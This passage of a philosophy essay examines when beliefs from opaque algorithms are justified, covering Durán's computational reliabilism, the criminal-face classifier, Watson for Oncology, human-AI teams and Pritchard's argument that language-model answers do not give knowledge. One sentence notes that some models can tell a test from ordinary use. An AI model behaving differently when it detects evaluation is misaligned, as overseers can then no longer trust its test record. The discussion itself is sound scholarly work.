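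His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical research and databases. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system organizes its information in a graph that links drugs, genes and diseases. The graph showed that baricitinib acts on proteins that help the virus enter cells and on proteins involved in inflammation, while some rival drugs do only part of this. A believer in transparency would say that the graph justified Richardson's belief in the result.

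When an algorithm has no such graph, a second program can try to explain it. One such program, LIME, approximates a complicated classifier with a much simpler one that behaves similarly on cases close to the one being explained. If the classifier diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might report that sneezing and a headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Explanations like these can reveal faults that a success rate doesn't show. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on whether there was snow in the picture. If nearly all the wolves in the test photographs were standing in snow, and nearly all the huskies weren't, its success rate would be very high. A user who learned that it relied on snow would know not to trust it to identify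 a husky photographed in snow.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the explaining program is usually opaque as well. A doctor who sees a coloured map of the parts of a mole that supposedly mattered can read it easily, but has no reason yet to think it is accurate. To get such a reason by the same method, the doctor would need a third program to explain the second.

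This objection goes too far if it means that nobody can ever trust an explanation. If the second program highlights the snow, someone can remove the snow from the image and see whether the classifier changes its answer. But this test treats the explaining program as an instrument whose reliability people have to check, so it supports reliabilism as much as transparency. The objection also doesn't apply to models simple enough to need no second program, such as a short list of rules. Cynthia Rudin has argued that sensitive fields such as medicine should exclude opaque algorithms for this reason.

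Even perfect transparency wouldn't be enough by itself to justify believing an algorithm's output. Anyone might be able to follow a ten-line program that predicts people's characters from their dates of birth, but they would also need a reason to think that its steps lead to the truth. For BenevolentAI, that reason came from what was known about viruses and inflammation.

### The 2018 version of computational reliabilism

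In 2004 Humphreys concluded that computational science has to stop insisting on transparency, and he later adopted a form of Goldman's reliabilism. Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people in general implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, which would explain why they use systems they can't follow.

Durán and Formanek worked the idea out under the name "computational reliabilism". Their formula applies Goldman's base clause to computers: if someone's belief about the results of a simulation comes from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified. Since nobody can establish the reliability of an essentially opaque simulation by following its steps, they listed four other sources of it:

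- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve. Validation, in a narrower sense than the usual one here, compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they give the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Techniques that have worked in earlier programs tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
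- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions behind a simulation and judge whether its results fall within a plausible range.

Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation well above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. They add that climate scientists have to rely more on experts because they have little data to compare their simulations with.

Their example of robustness analysis comes from Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two models. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the country into local populations and assumed that people within each one mix evenly. The two models produced very similar peak times, but the share of people affected was 5% to 10% larger in the second because of the assumption of even mixing.

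This agreement is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how finely one models people's contacts, but weaker evidence that the timing is right. Ajelli's team started both models from the same conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

### Performance, science and acceptance

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He now calls the sources "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three types:

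| Type of indicator | What it covers | Durán's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, handling of data, tests on unfamiliar data, maintenance | Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing, with cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism |
| Scientific practice | How well the algorithm incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field | BenevolentAI's graph, which draws on established knowledge of genes, drugs and diseases |
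| Social construction of reliability | Whether scientists and other communities accept the algorithm and its results after debate and attempts to replicate them | The debate about whether baricitinib would leave some COVID-19 patients open to other infections |

The therapy machine shows that indicators can also count against an algorithm. Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Richardson's team largely agreed and accepted limits on when one could rely on BenevolentAI's recommendation.

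Durán holds that no single type of indicator is enough. An algorithm can perform well technically but have no scientific basis, and one with both can still give a recommendation that other experts have good reason to restrict. How much each indicator matters depends on the algorithm, its purpose and the community using it. He acknowledges having no general method for weighing indicators against each other, so the theory gives little guidance when they conflict.

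Acceptance by a community is the most doubtful of the three. Astrologers accept one another's methods after plenty of debate, but their agreement isn't evidence of reliability because they would probably have agreed even if the methods didn't work. Scientific acceptance is better evidence only to the extent that scientists would have withheld it if the results had been bad.

### The "criminal face" classifier

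Durán's main example of an algorithm that performs well but doesn't justify belief is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network labelled each person "criminal" or "non-criminal" from the face alone. Wu and Zhang reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.9540. They also announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", which says that the faces of law-abiding people resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

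Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but the AUC measures something else. Such a network gives each face a score, and a cutoff then turns the scores into labels. If s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen "criminal" and s₀ that of a randomly chosen "non-criminal", then, ignoring ties:

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀)

So the network ranked the "criminal" above the "non-criminal" in about 95% of such pairs. This figure doesn't depend on the cutoff, but the share of correct labels does. If the cutoff were so high that the network called nobody a criminal, it would have labeled roughly 60% of the photographs correctly, and the AUC would still have been 0.9540. If the two groups were the same size and their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the network would label about 88% of the faces correctly at the best cutoff.

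Outside the sample, most of the network's "criminal" labels could be wrong, just as most of the doctor's positive results were wrong when the condition was rare. Suppose the network classifies 88% of each group correctly. In a population where 1% belong in the "criminal" group, only about 7% of its "criminal" labels will be correct.

Wu and Zhang also checked that the network hadn't simply memorized the photographs. They assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its average accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance, with a false negative rate of about 51% and a false positive rate close to 50%. When they changed the network's architecture, they got results similar to the original.

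The random labels show that the original success came from a real difference between the two sets of photographs. They don't show that the difference was in the faces. Suppose everyone in one set had been photographed with a different kind of camera. The network could have learned to recognize the camera, and shuffling the labels would have ruined that clue as thoroughly as it would ruin a clue in the shape of a mouth. (Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle, clothing and similar differences, but the shuffling can't establish that they succeeded.)

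Durán himself objects that the network has no connection with what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime. It has good technical indicators but no scientific ones. He concludes that Wu and Zhang aren't justified in believing, on the basis of someone's face, that the person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

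The verdict is surely right, but "however accurate" is odd coming from a reliabilist. If the network's accusations were nearly always true, wherever people used it, Goldman would count the resulting beliefs as justified, as he would beliefs from a reliable sense that nobody understands. The comparison with Ptolemy suggests a better explanation of the verdict. Ptolemy's astronomy justified beliefs about where Mars would appear, but not about what Mars goes round. Similarly, Wu and Zhang's tests support beliefs about which of two sets a photograph resembles, but not about whether the person in it has committed a crime, because the labels record what police and courts decided and the tests covered only one collection of photographs. On this explanation, the scientific indicators matter because they help people see which beliefs a test supports.

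Durán also calls Wu and Zhang's appeal to the AUC circular because it justifies an output by the functions that computed it. But the AUC comes from comparing the network's answers with labels the network didn't produce, so it is an external check, though a limited one. Durán himself lists high accuracy among the technical indicators.

### Watson for Oncology

An algorithm with scientific credentials can still fail when it is used in a new place. IBM's Watson for Oncology analysed cancer patients' data and recommended treatments. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, because its developers build in the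 habits and assumptions of one place.

This is plausible, and Buijsman's proposal to count only cases similar to the actual one would give the same result. But agreeing with local doctors isn't quite the same as being right, since the doctors may have been mistaken, or the best treatment may depend on which drugs a country's health service pays for. Nobody can say how reliable Watson was without first deciding what would have made a recommendation correct.

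### Whether indicators make an algorithm reliable

Some indicators, such as careful selection of training data, help to make an algorithm reliable. Others, such as tests of its accuracy on new cases, only give evidence that it is reliable, although the results may lead somebody to fix it. In a preprint of his chapter, Durán (2025) wrote that every indicator has a "reliability-conferring property". In the published version, he writes more cautiously that indicators either have this property or serve as means of conferring reliability, and he declines to settle the point.

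Suppose a student trains a network carelessly and nobody tests it, but by luck it is right 99% of the time in every setting where people use it. Durán defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time, then adds that people must have built and maintained it in accordance with the reliability indicators to achieve this. If this is a claim about what causes a system to be reliable, the student's network is a counterexample. If it is an extra condition on justification, computational reliabilism would become a demand for good design and checking, and Goldman's term "reliabilism" would no longer fit.

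Durán calls his theory externalist because the indicators lie outside the algorithm. Epistemologists usually ask whether they lie outside the believer's mind. A doctor who has read a test report has its contents in mind, even though the report lies outside the algorithm. Conversely, a complete explanation of the algorithm's inner workings is in nobody's mind if nobody has opened the file containing it. So the theory is externalist in the usual sense only if it allows believers to be justified without knowing about the indicators.

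Durán has given different answers to this. In his 2026 definition, a person is justified if and only if a reliable system generated the output, and the person doesn't need to know anything about the system. But an earlier preprint by Durán requires the person to have "identified the appropriate reliability indicators", which is possible only if the person knows about them. Durán and Formanek tried to combine the two. In their first step, a researcher can rely on a simulation without showing that it is reliable. In the second, a researcher who believes that a verification method is reliable has to give reasons for that belief. These reasons may rest on further methods that need reasons too, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

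Alston distinguishes being justified from showing that one is justified. A radiologist may be justified in believing an output because the system is reliable, while the hospital that bought the system needs the indicators to defend its choice. This is probably the best way to understand the theory, and it ends the regress for the radiologist, but it leaves Goldman's account of justified belief unchanged. Durán adds an account of how people find out whether an opaque algorithm is reliable, which Goldman didn't provide.

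*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three difficulties. One is that the properties that are supposed to show an algorithm is reliable don't automatically transmit warrant to it. A skilled programmer may use sound mathematics and well-tested modules and still write a bad program. Likewise, the scientific credentials of Watson's makers didn't guarantee good advice in Korea.

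Another is that an artefact's reliability may depend on its internal features. An engineer who wants to know how a bridge will behave in an unprecedented storm has to study its structure, because its record in ordinary weather isn't enough. Likewise, the husky classifier's reliability in new places depends on what it responds to. Durán could reply that people can discover this from outside, by trying the classifier on wolves without snow. But they are more likely to think of that test if they suspect that the snow matters.

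Alvarado's remaining challenge is "error-related opacity". When an opaque system goes wrong, its users may be unable to tell whether the cause is the program, the method or a change in the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has made the same complaint about deep learning. People can learn from a success rate how often to expect mistakes, but not which outputs to doubt or how to prevent the next mistake.

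### Rare but serious errors

In 2020 Humphreys argued against a simple reliabilism about algorithms. He held that an error can be statistically insignificant but so serious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as a source of knowledge. Suppose a face recognition system has always identified the right suspect and then wrongly places one innocent person at the scene of a crime. Its success rate hardly changes, but on Humphreys's view that single error can be enough reason to stop judging the system reliable.

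Durán's real example is the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software failed because a number representing horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value that could be stored in the space allotted to it. Engineers had taken the module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Durán says that someone who judged reliability only by how often the software had worked would have had to call it reliable.

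He defends computational reliabilism by adding four conditions:

- Bad luck. If a serious error doesn't recur when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it may have been a random glitch, and they can keep their opinion of the algorithm. If it recurs, the fault is probably systematic.
- Changed conditions. An indicator supports an algorithm only in conditions like those in which the indicator itself is dependable. When people started wearing masks during the pandemic, users of face recognition should have suspended judgment about it, not given up on it for good. (Durán calls this "conditional reliability", but it has nothing to do with Goldman's inferences from true premises.)
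- Better indicators. If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the old one, people have to revise their view. Someone who trusted the criminal face classifier because of its measurements of faces should give this up on learning what criminologists know about the causes of crime.
- Community scrutiny. When nobody has thought of the relevant indicator, debate among experts can take precedence over the others. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. A look at her medical history would have exposed the mistake.

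The condition about luck is the weakest. Most software responds the same way to the same input, so an error that affects one input in a million will recur whenever someone repeats that input. Rerunning the program can identify a temporary hardware fault, but it doesn't show which errors should change people's minds. Nobody could relaunch the rocket, and Durán discusses that case under "better indicators" instead.

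On Ariane 5's flight path, the number would have been too big on every launch, so the rocket may not be an example of a rare error. The software was reliable for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5, and the engineers mistakenly applied a success rate from one range of cases to another. A reliabilist can say this without giving serious errors any special weight.

The face recognition case is different because errors there might be rare. If a system misidentifies one person in 10,000 and police forces run a million searches, about 100 innocent people will come under suspicion. Calling the system too dangerous to use without other evidence is a judgment about what to do with its outputs, not about how often they are true. Durán's conditions cover when people should reconsider whether an algorithm is reliable, not how much harm a reliable one may do.

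Humphreys still has a point about evidence, because even a reliabilist who cares only about how often an algorithm is right can rationally change their opinion of it much more after one bizarre error than after one ordinary error. When a classifier mistakes an overturned school bus for a snowplough, the error suggests that it doesn't recognize buses in anything like the way people do, and that its good record may not extend to unfamiliar pictures. Confusing a bus with a coach would lower its success rate just as much, but wouldn't suggest either of these things.

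### What the user has to know

Durán attributes reliability to the algorithm or to the wider system around it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that this leaves out part of the process, because a belief also depends on how the user interprets the output. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced user concludes that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows how the program calculates that percentage is more careful. The output is the same in both cases, but perhaps only the developer is forming beliefs reliably.

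Their main example is a rescue robot from a German research project called KIARA, which maps radiation in places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The map works for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation may come from other sources as well. Gamma radiation can also mask alpha and beta radiation. A police officer who doesn't know these limits could form a dangerous false belief from an accurate display.

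Goldman could welcome this improvement, since he always judged the process in the believer's head. But Schmidt and Blatt go further. They think that computational reliabilism should guide people's actions, and nobody can act on the bare fact that a system is reliable. A responsible user therefore also needs an internal justification, that is, reasons to think the process is reliable. They conclude that the theory is really a hybrid of externalism and internalism.

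They also argue that the required success rate rises with the stakes. This follows from pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something can depend on the practical importance of being right. For example, someone who remembers that a bank is open on Saturdays may seem to know that it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but not if a mistake would be disastrous.

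One can explain much of this without letting the stakes affect knowledge. Suppose the map shows no radiation in a room, and entering a contaminated room would be k times as bad as needlessly staying out of a safe one. If p is the probability that the room is safe, the officer should go in only if the expected harm of entering is smaller than that of staying out:

(1 − p)k < p, or p > k / (k + 1)

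If k is 9, the officer needs to be more than 90% sure. If k is 999, the officer needs to be more than 99.9% sure, and it would take almost 3,000 trials without an error to show that the map is that reliable. The officer could therefore be justified in believing that the room is safe but not in entering it. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that pragmatic encroachment is controversial, but their practical advice doesn't depend on it.

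Because few police officers could collect the evidence themselves, Schmidt and Blatt propose that certifiers do it. These would be independent institutions that have recognized standards and are open to public criticism. The developers would give them a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, important design choices and expected problems. The certifiers would also test whether trained users interpret the outputs correctly. This brings back a limited form of transparency, since the certifiers, though not the officer, need to know something about the inner workings to look for likely errors.

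The officer then has a reason to trust the instrument, like the nurse who has read her thermometer's certificate, and this may be enough to satisfy BonJour. Certification also means that users don't have to validate every system themselves, which would be impossible. But a plain stamp of approval is not specific enough to help. If the certificate reads "Certified for detecting radiation from solid objects", the officer has a reason to hesitate in a contaminated laboratory.

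### When people and AI systems decide together

If reliability depends partly on the user, one can treat the user and the AI system as a team and measure how often the team is right. Researchers often hope for complementarity, which means that the team makes fewer errors than either member would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use this definition, where L stands for a measure of error on the same set of cases:

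L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

In a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI often did better than people alone, but on average the teams did not beat whichever of the two did better alone. The teams did worse than this on prediction tasks and better on creative tasks such as producing images or text. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence didn't reliably help.

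Ferrario and colleagues propose to treat past complementarity as one technical indicator that a team is reliable. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive". Some invented figures show why it can't be what reliability consists in:

| Team | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Complementary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competent members | 20% wrong | 15% wrong | 12% wrong | Yes |
| Two poor members | 50% wrong | 48% wrong | 45% wrong | Yes |
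| A human who always defers to an excellent AI | 20% wrong | 1% wrong | 1% wrong | No |

The last team is by far the most reliable, although the human adds nothing to its accuracy. Complementarity is therefore useful for deciding whether the human and the AI should work together, but a patient who wants to know whether to believe the team's diagnosis needs its error rate. A team's average accuracy may also improve while its accuracy for some groups of patients gets worse. And a small gain in accuracy may not be worth an extra hour of a doctor's time on each case.

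Ferrario and colleagues apply their definition to third parties such as patients, students and regulators. A patient is justified in believing the team's output if and only if a reliable process of interaction produced it. As with Durán's radiologist, the patient doesn't strictly need to know that the process is reliable. But Ferrario and colleagues also want the theory to help third parties decide when to accept an output, and to do that, third parties need to hear about the indicators. So they suggest a short checklist of what researchers should report about a team.

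### From a reliable diagnosis to a treatment

Durán and Jongsma apply computational reliabilism to medicine and conclude that doctors can be justified in believing a diagnosis from an algorithm they can't follow. Doctors should still train to use such systems and work with the specialists who build them. Reliability is necessary but not sufficient to justify acting on a diagnosis. Someone also has to take responsibility for the decision and respect the patient's wishes. For example, a system might reliably predict that a treatment will add three months to a patient's life, but the patient might reasonably decline it.

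Acting on a reliable prediction can also make it false. Durán discusses a system that Rich Caruana and colleagues studied in 2015, which predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. The data supported this because hospitals had been giving these patients more intensive care, which was why so many of them recovered. Durán says that doctors found the system unreliable because they expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone.

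The prediction was therefore reliable for patients who received the usual care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low score would remove the care that had made the score accurate. No test on past patients would reveal this problem, because all the asthmatics among them had been treated as asthmatics. Knowing why the system gives asthmatics a low score helps, so a transparent model has an advantage here over an opaque one with the same success rate.

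## Answers from language models

A language model learns from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Unlike the pneumonia system, which answered one question about one kind of patient, it will answer almost any question in fluent prose, and its user often has no other evidence for the answer. Suppose Theo asks a language model when his town's library opened. It correctly answers 1907, and he believes it. The model is right about 95% of questions like this one. If that is reliable enough, Goldman's theory implies that Theo's belief is justified. But Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that people in Theo's position don't gain knowledge from the answers they read.

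### A parachute that usually opens

Pritchard accepts that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, may be right most of the time. His argument has six steps:

1. To trust a source of information is, at least in part, to rely on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the hoped-for outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
3. A high success rate doesn't guarantee safety.
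4. Knowledge also requires safety, so a true belief isn't knowledge if its basis could easily have led to a false one.
5. Generative AI could easily give a false answer, even though most of its answers are true.
6. So someone whose only basis for a belief is that a generative AI produced it doesn't have knowledge.

He illustrates the third step with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. Nobody would trust it. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve to make sure a failure couldn't easily happen, not because the main parachute's success rate is low.

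The parachute example does little to separate safety from reliability. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is terrible by the standard of reliability alone. If the reserve has the same failure rate and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps, so the reserve improves reliability as well as safety. If two parachutes each failed once in a million jumps but only one had frequent near misses, a skydiver who was certain of both figures would have little reason to prefer the one without them. Near misses are alarming mainly because they suggest that the true failure rate is worse than the record. The lottery, which Pritchard also uses, is a better example for him. Rosa's belief that her ticket had lost was far more reliable than any parachute, but she still didn't seem to know that it had lost.

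The fifth step rests on "hallucinations", the false statements, with invented sources, that models sometimes produce. Pritchard thinks a model that makes a false statement is neither trying to be accurate, like an expert who makes a mistake, nor saying something it believes is false, like a liar. It will usually withdraw the statement as soon as the user objects. He describes models with Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference", and concludes that false answers can easily turn up among the true ones.

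But indifference to the truth doesn't make a source unsafe. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, and a good one is safe to rely on. (He compares models to thermometers himself when he argues that models don't believe anything.) His example of AI systems that describe pictures is better evidence, because it shows directly that a tiny change can turn a true answer into a false one. Such a system may describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, although people can't see any difference between the two.

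### Which answers could easily have been false

A model may sometimes invent dates even though it could not easily have given Theo a false one. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so he can test this by asking the same question many times, in different words and in fresh conversations. If he gets 1907 every time, his answer was stable, but if he gets various other years half the time, he was lucky.

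A model can give answers of both kinds. For example, it might always answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and get each of the other 10 right half the time, for an overall success rate of 95%. If the process type is "believing this model", every resulting belief comes from a process that is right 95% of the time. If the type is "believing this model about this question", the process is right 100% of the time for each of the 90 questions and 50% of the time for each of the other 10. A reliabilist can use the narrower types to agree with Pritchard about the 10 while rejecting his conclusion about the 90.

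He has a good answer to this, because defenders of safety also consider similar questions, as they do with guesses at theorems. Theo would have believed an invented date for the town hall just as readily, since he can't tell which answers are stable. Whether that prevents Theo from knowing about the library depends on how similar the two questions are. Buijsman faced the same difficulty about the range of cases. A stable answer can also be false, since a model that learned a wrong date from its training text might give that date every time.

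Another reply is that the bare model is unsafe, but the checks around it are part of the process, as with Lean. Suppose a second program compares each answer with the library's own records, passes every true one and stops 19 of 20 false ones. Someone who believes only the answers that pass is wrong about once in 380 times, compared with once in 20 without the check.

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they scrutinize its answers and have independent support for them. He doesn't discuss whether that support can come from checks the user knows nothing about, but his own example suggests that it can. Few readers know how a newspaper checks the lottery results it prints, yet he thinks that someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper knows it, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

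(He also defines reliability purely as a high probability of being right. On some readings that also take in other possible circumstances, reliability may entail safety. Pritchard mentions this possibility in a note and doubts it.)

### What the error rates measure

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary tests encourage models to make things up. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can never lower the score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will therefore get models that guess.

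OpenAI published figures that September which show what a plain accuracy score leaves out. It had given two small models, both now out of date, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The first model has slightly higher accuracy, but a person who believes every answer they get will be wrong about three times out of four with the first model and a little over half the time with the second. The last column gives the figure this person needs, much as the doctor with the medical test needed to know how often a positive result is right. These questions are harder than most that people ask, so the figures don't show how often the models are right in ordinary use.

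Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that rewards a model for declining to answer when it should. The test states a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when the threshold is 90%. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t, by the same calculation as for the police officer with the radiation map. To score well, a model has to be calibrated, at least around the threshold.

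They also argued that after the first stage of training, models should often be wrong about facts that appear only once in the training text, because such facts follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect false answers about at least a fifth of birthdays. The opening of a small-town library may well be such a fact. Theo would then be relying on his model where it is least reliable, however reliable it is on average.

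Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use, which weakens the inference from a good test record to reliability.

### A speaker or an instrument?

Theo's exchange with the model resembles asking a librarian, but the model is also a device, like a thermometer. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right, and the choice between them may affect both what has to be reliable and whether Theo needs a reason to rely on the model.

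Sanford Goldberg argued that when a hearer believes a speaker, the process that has to be reliable includes what went on in the speaker's mind. He compared testimony with memory. A remembered belief is justified only if it was formed well in the first place, and a hearer's belief likewise depends on how the speaker formed theirs. He didn't extend this to instruments, because an instrument can't be rational or responsible. He treated a thermometer as part of the surroundings in which its reader forms a belief.

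Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, objects that people do evaluate instruments for reliability. In his example, someone who has been inside all day learns that it is about 35°C outside, either from a person who has just come in or from a thermometer on the wall. In both cases, how good the belief is seems to depend on how reliable the source is. He therefore includes the thermometer's workings in the process that produces the belief. He suggests that such a process could extend to things that process information, such as a calculating instrument, but not to things that merely carry it, such as the rings that record a tree's age. A language model would then be part of the process too.

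This dispute makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose ten question-answering apps look equally good. Nine are right 95% of the time and one is right 50% of the time, so people who pick an app and believe it are right 90.5% of the time on average. Theo's sister has the bad one. For Michaelian, her process includes the app and is right half the time. Goldberg treats the app as part of her surroundings rather than her process, but he can hold those surroundings fixed when he assesses her reliability, which also gives 50%. They would disagree about whether she is justified only if Goldberg counted what would have happened with the other nine apps.

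The classification matters more for what Theo himself needs. According to Sosa's account, as Iizuka (2024) presents it in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, an instrument must be reliable and its user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as a run of good results or a recommendation. For testimony, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that reductionists require positive reasons for thinking that the speaker is reliable. Burge does not require such reasons. So if Theo has no idea how good his model is, Sosa's account and reductionism both count against him, and he is justified only if something like Burge's view is correct.

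Most philosophers who have written about testimony would deny him that. Faria (2024) reports in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* that the orthodox position treats chatbots as instruments at most, because a testifier has to believe what it testifies and intend to testify it. Pritchard likewise argues that nobody should trust a model as they would trust a person, since a trustworthy informant has to believe what they say. He discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job. He thinks her pupils might feel betrayed if they found out she doesn't believe it, but that they can and should rely on what she teaches them. If they can learn about evolution from someone who doesn't believe in it, then a model's lack of beliefs can't be what prevents Theo from learning about the library.

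Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony fit beliefs acquired from a language model. Theories of instruments were made for gauges and indicator lights, so they evaluate the mechanism and the user's eyesight but not the content of a sentence. Theories of testimony assume a human speaker. He also rejects the idea that a model passes on the testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those people did not intend to testify to its users. He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source in ordinary language. Iizuka fairly objects that this leaves open when such beliefs are justified.

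Ted Mark makes a more informative suggestion in the abstract of a talk at UC Irvine (2026). He treats a model's output as a report of what some speaker, such as an expert, would say. The expert and the report then both have to be reliable. If the expert would be right 95% of the time and the model's reports of experts are correct 90% of the time, independently of whether the experts are right, Theo gets a correct report of a correct answer only 85.5% of the time.

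Iizuka points out that the user's own judgement is part of the process as well. Let a be the probability that the model's answer is true, and b the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the model is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the user's beliefs will be true. A discerning user can therefore form good beliefs from a poor source. But if the user judges correctly only 50% of the time, 60% of their beliefs will be true, the same as if they had believed every answer. A historian of the town might judge a date for the library correctly much more than 50% of the time, but Theo might not, because he can judge only by how confident the sentence sounds.

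### Reliable answers without reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliabilist justification, which comes from passing on information reliably, from reflective justification, which requires a person to understand why a claim is true or, failing that, to keep evaluating the sources they depend on. He argues that models reliably transmit information for which people have already found the reasons, but don't have those reasons themselves. He also argues that as people come to depend on accurate answers, they have less incentive to seek understanding, and that a society that does this on a large scale will produce less reflective knowledge. He wants individuals, institutions and perhaps legislators to set standards for how people use the models.

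His view that only the reflective kind of justification produces knowledge is a stronger form of BonJour's demand, and it has the same difficulty explaining how dogs and small children can know things. His account of transmission has also become too narrow. When OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, they were not passing on a result that someone had already established. A reader of the proof could still acquire the reasons for the result, but those reasons came from the models' output.

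People can worry about dependence without accepting either claim. People can find out that a model is wrong only if somebody has another way of getting the answer. If everyone in Theo's town asks the same model about the library, their agreement is no better evidence than that of two fuel gauges connected to the same float. Someone has to keep reading the library's records, but it needn't be Theo. The worry therefore supports a duty for some people to check, not a condition that everyone else must meet to have knowledge.

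### A doctor who disagrees

Doctors are among those supposed to have another way of getting the answer. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of clinical experts. It first chooses questions about the patient's history and the physical examination, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

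EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports a study that tested Microsoft's system and individual physicians on simulated cases. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians had no specialist teams to consult, and the study didn't measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

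Other studies from 2026 suggest that the advantage extends beyond this benchmark but depends on the task. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's model o1 did better than physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that models were very accurate about the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. "Believing the model about a patient" is therefore too broad a type of process.

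Suppose Leila, an emergency doctor, thinks a patient has one disease, and a system like Microsoft's gives another. Assume that she is as accurate as the physicians in the study, that the system is as accurate on her patients as it was on the emergency cases, and that their mistakes are independent. In 100 of her cases, the system alone will be right in about 42, she alone in 9, both in 38, and neither in 11. If they never make the same mistake, they will disagree in about 62 cases. The system will be right in 68% of these, she will be right in 15%, and both will be wrong in 17%.

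The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a case that confuses one may also confuse the other. But even without that assumption, if she were right in all 20 cases that the system gets wrong, she would be right in only 27% of their disagreements.

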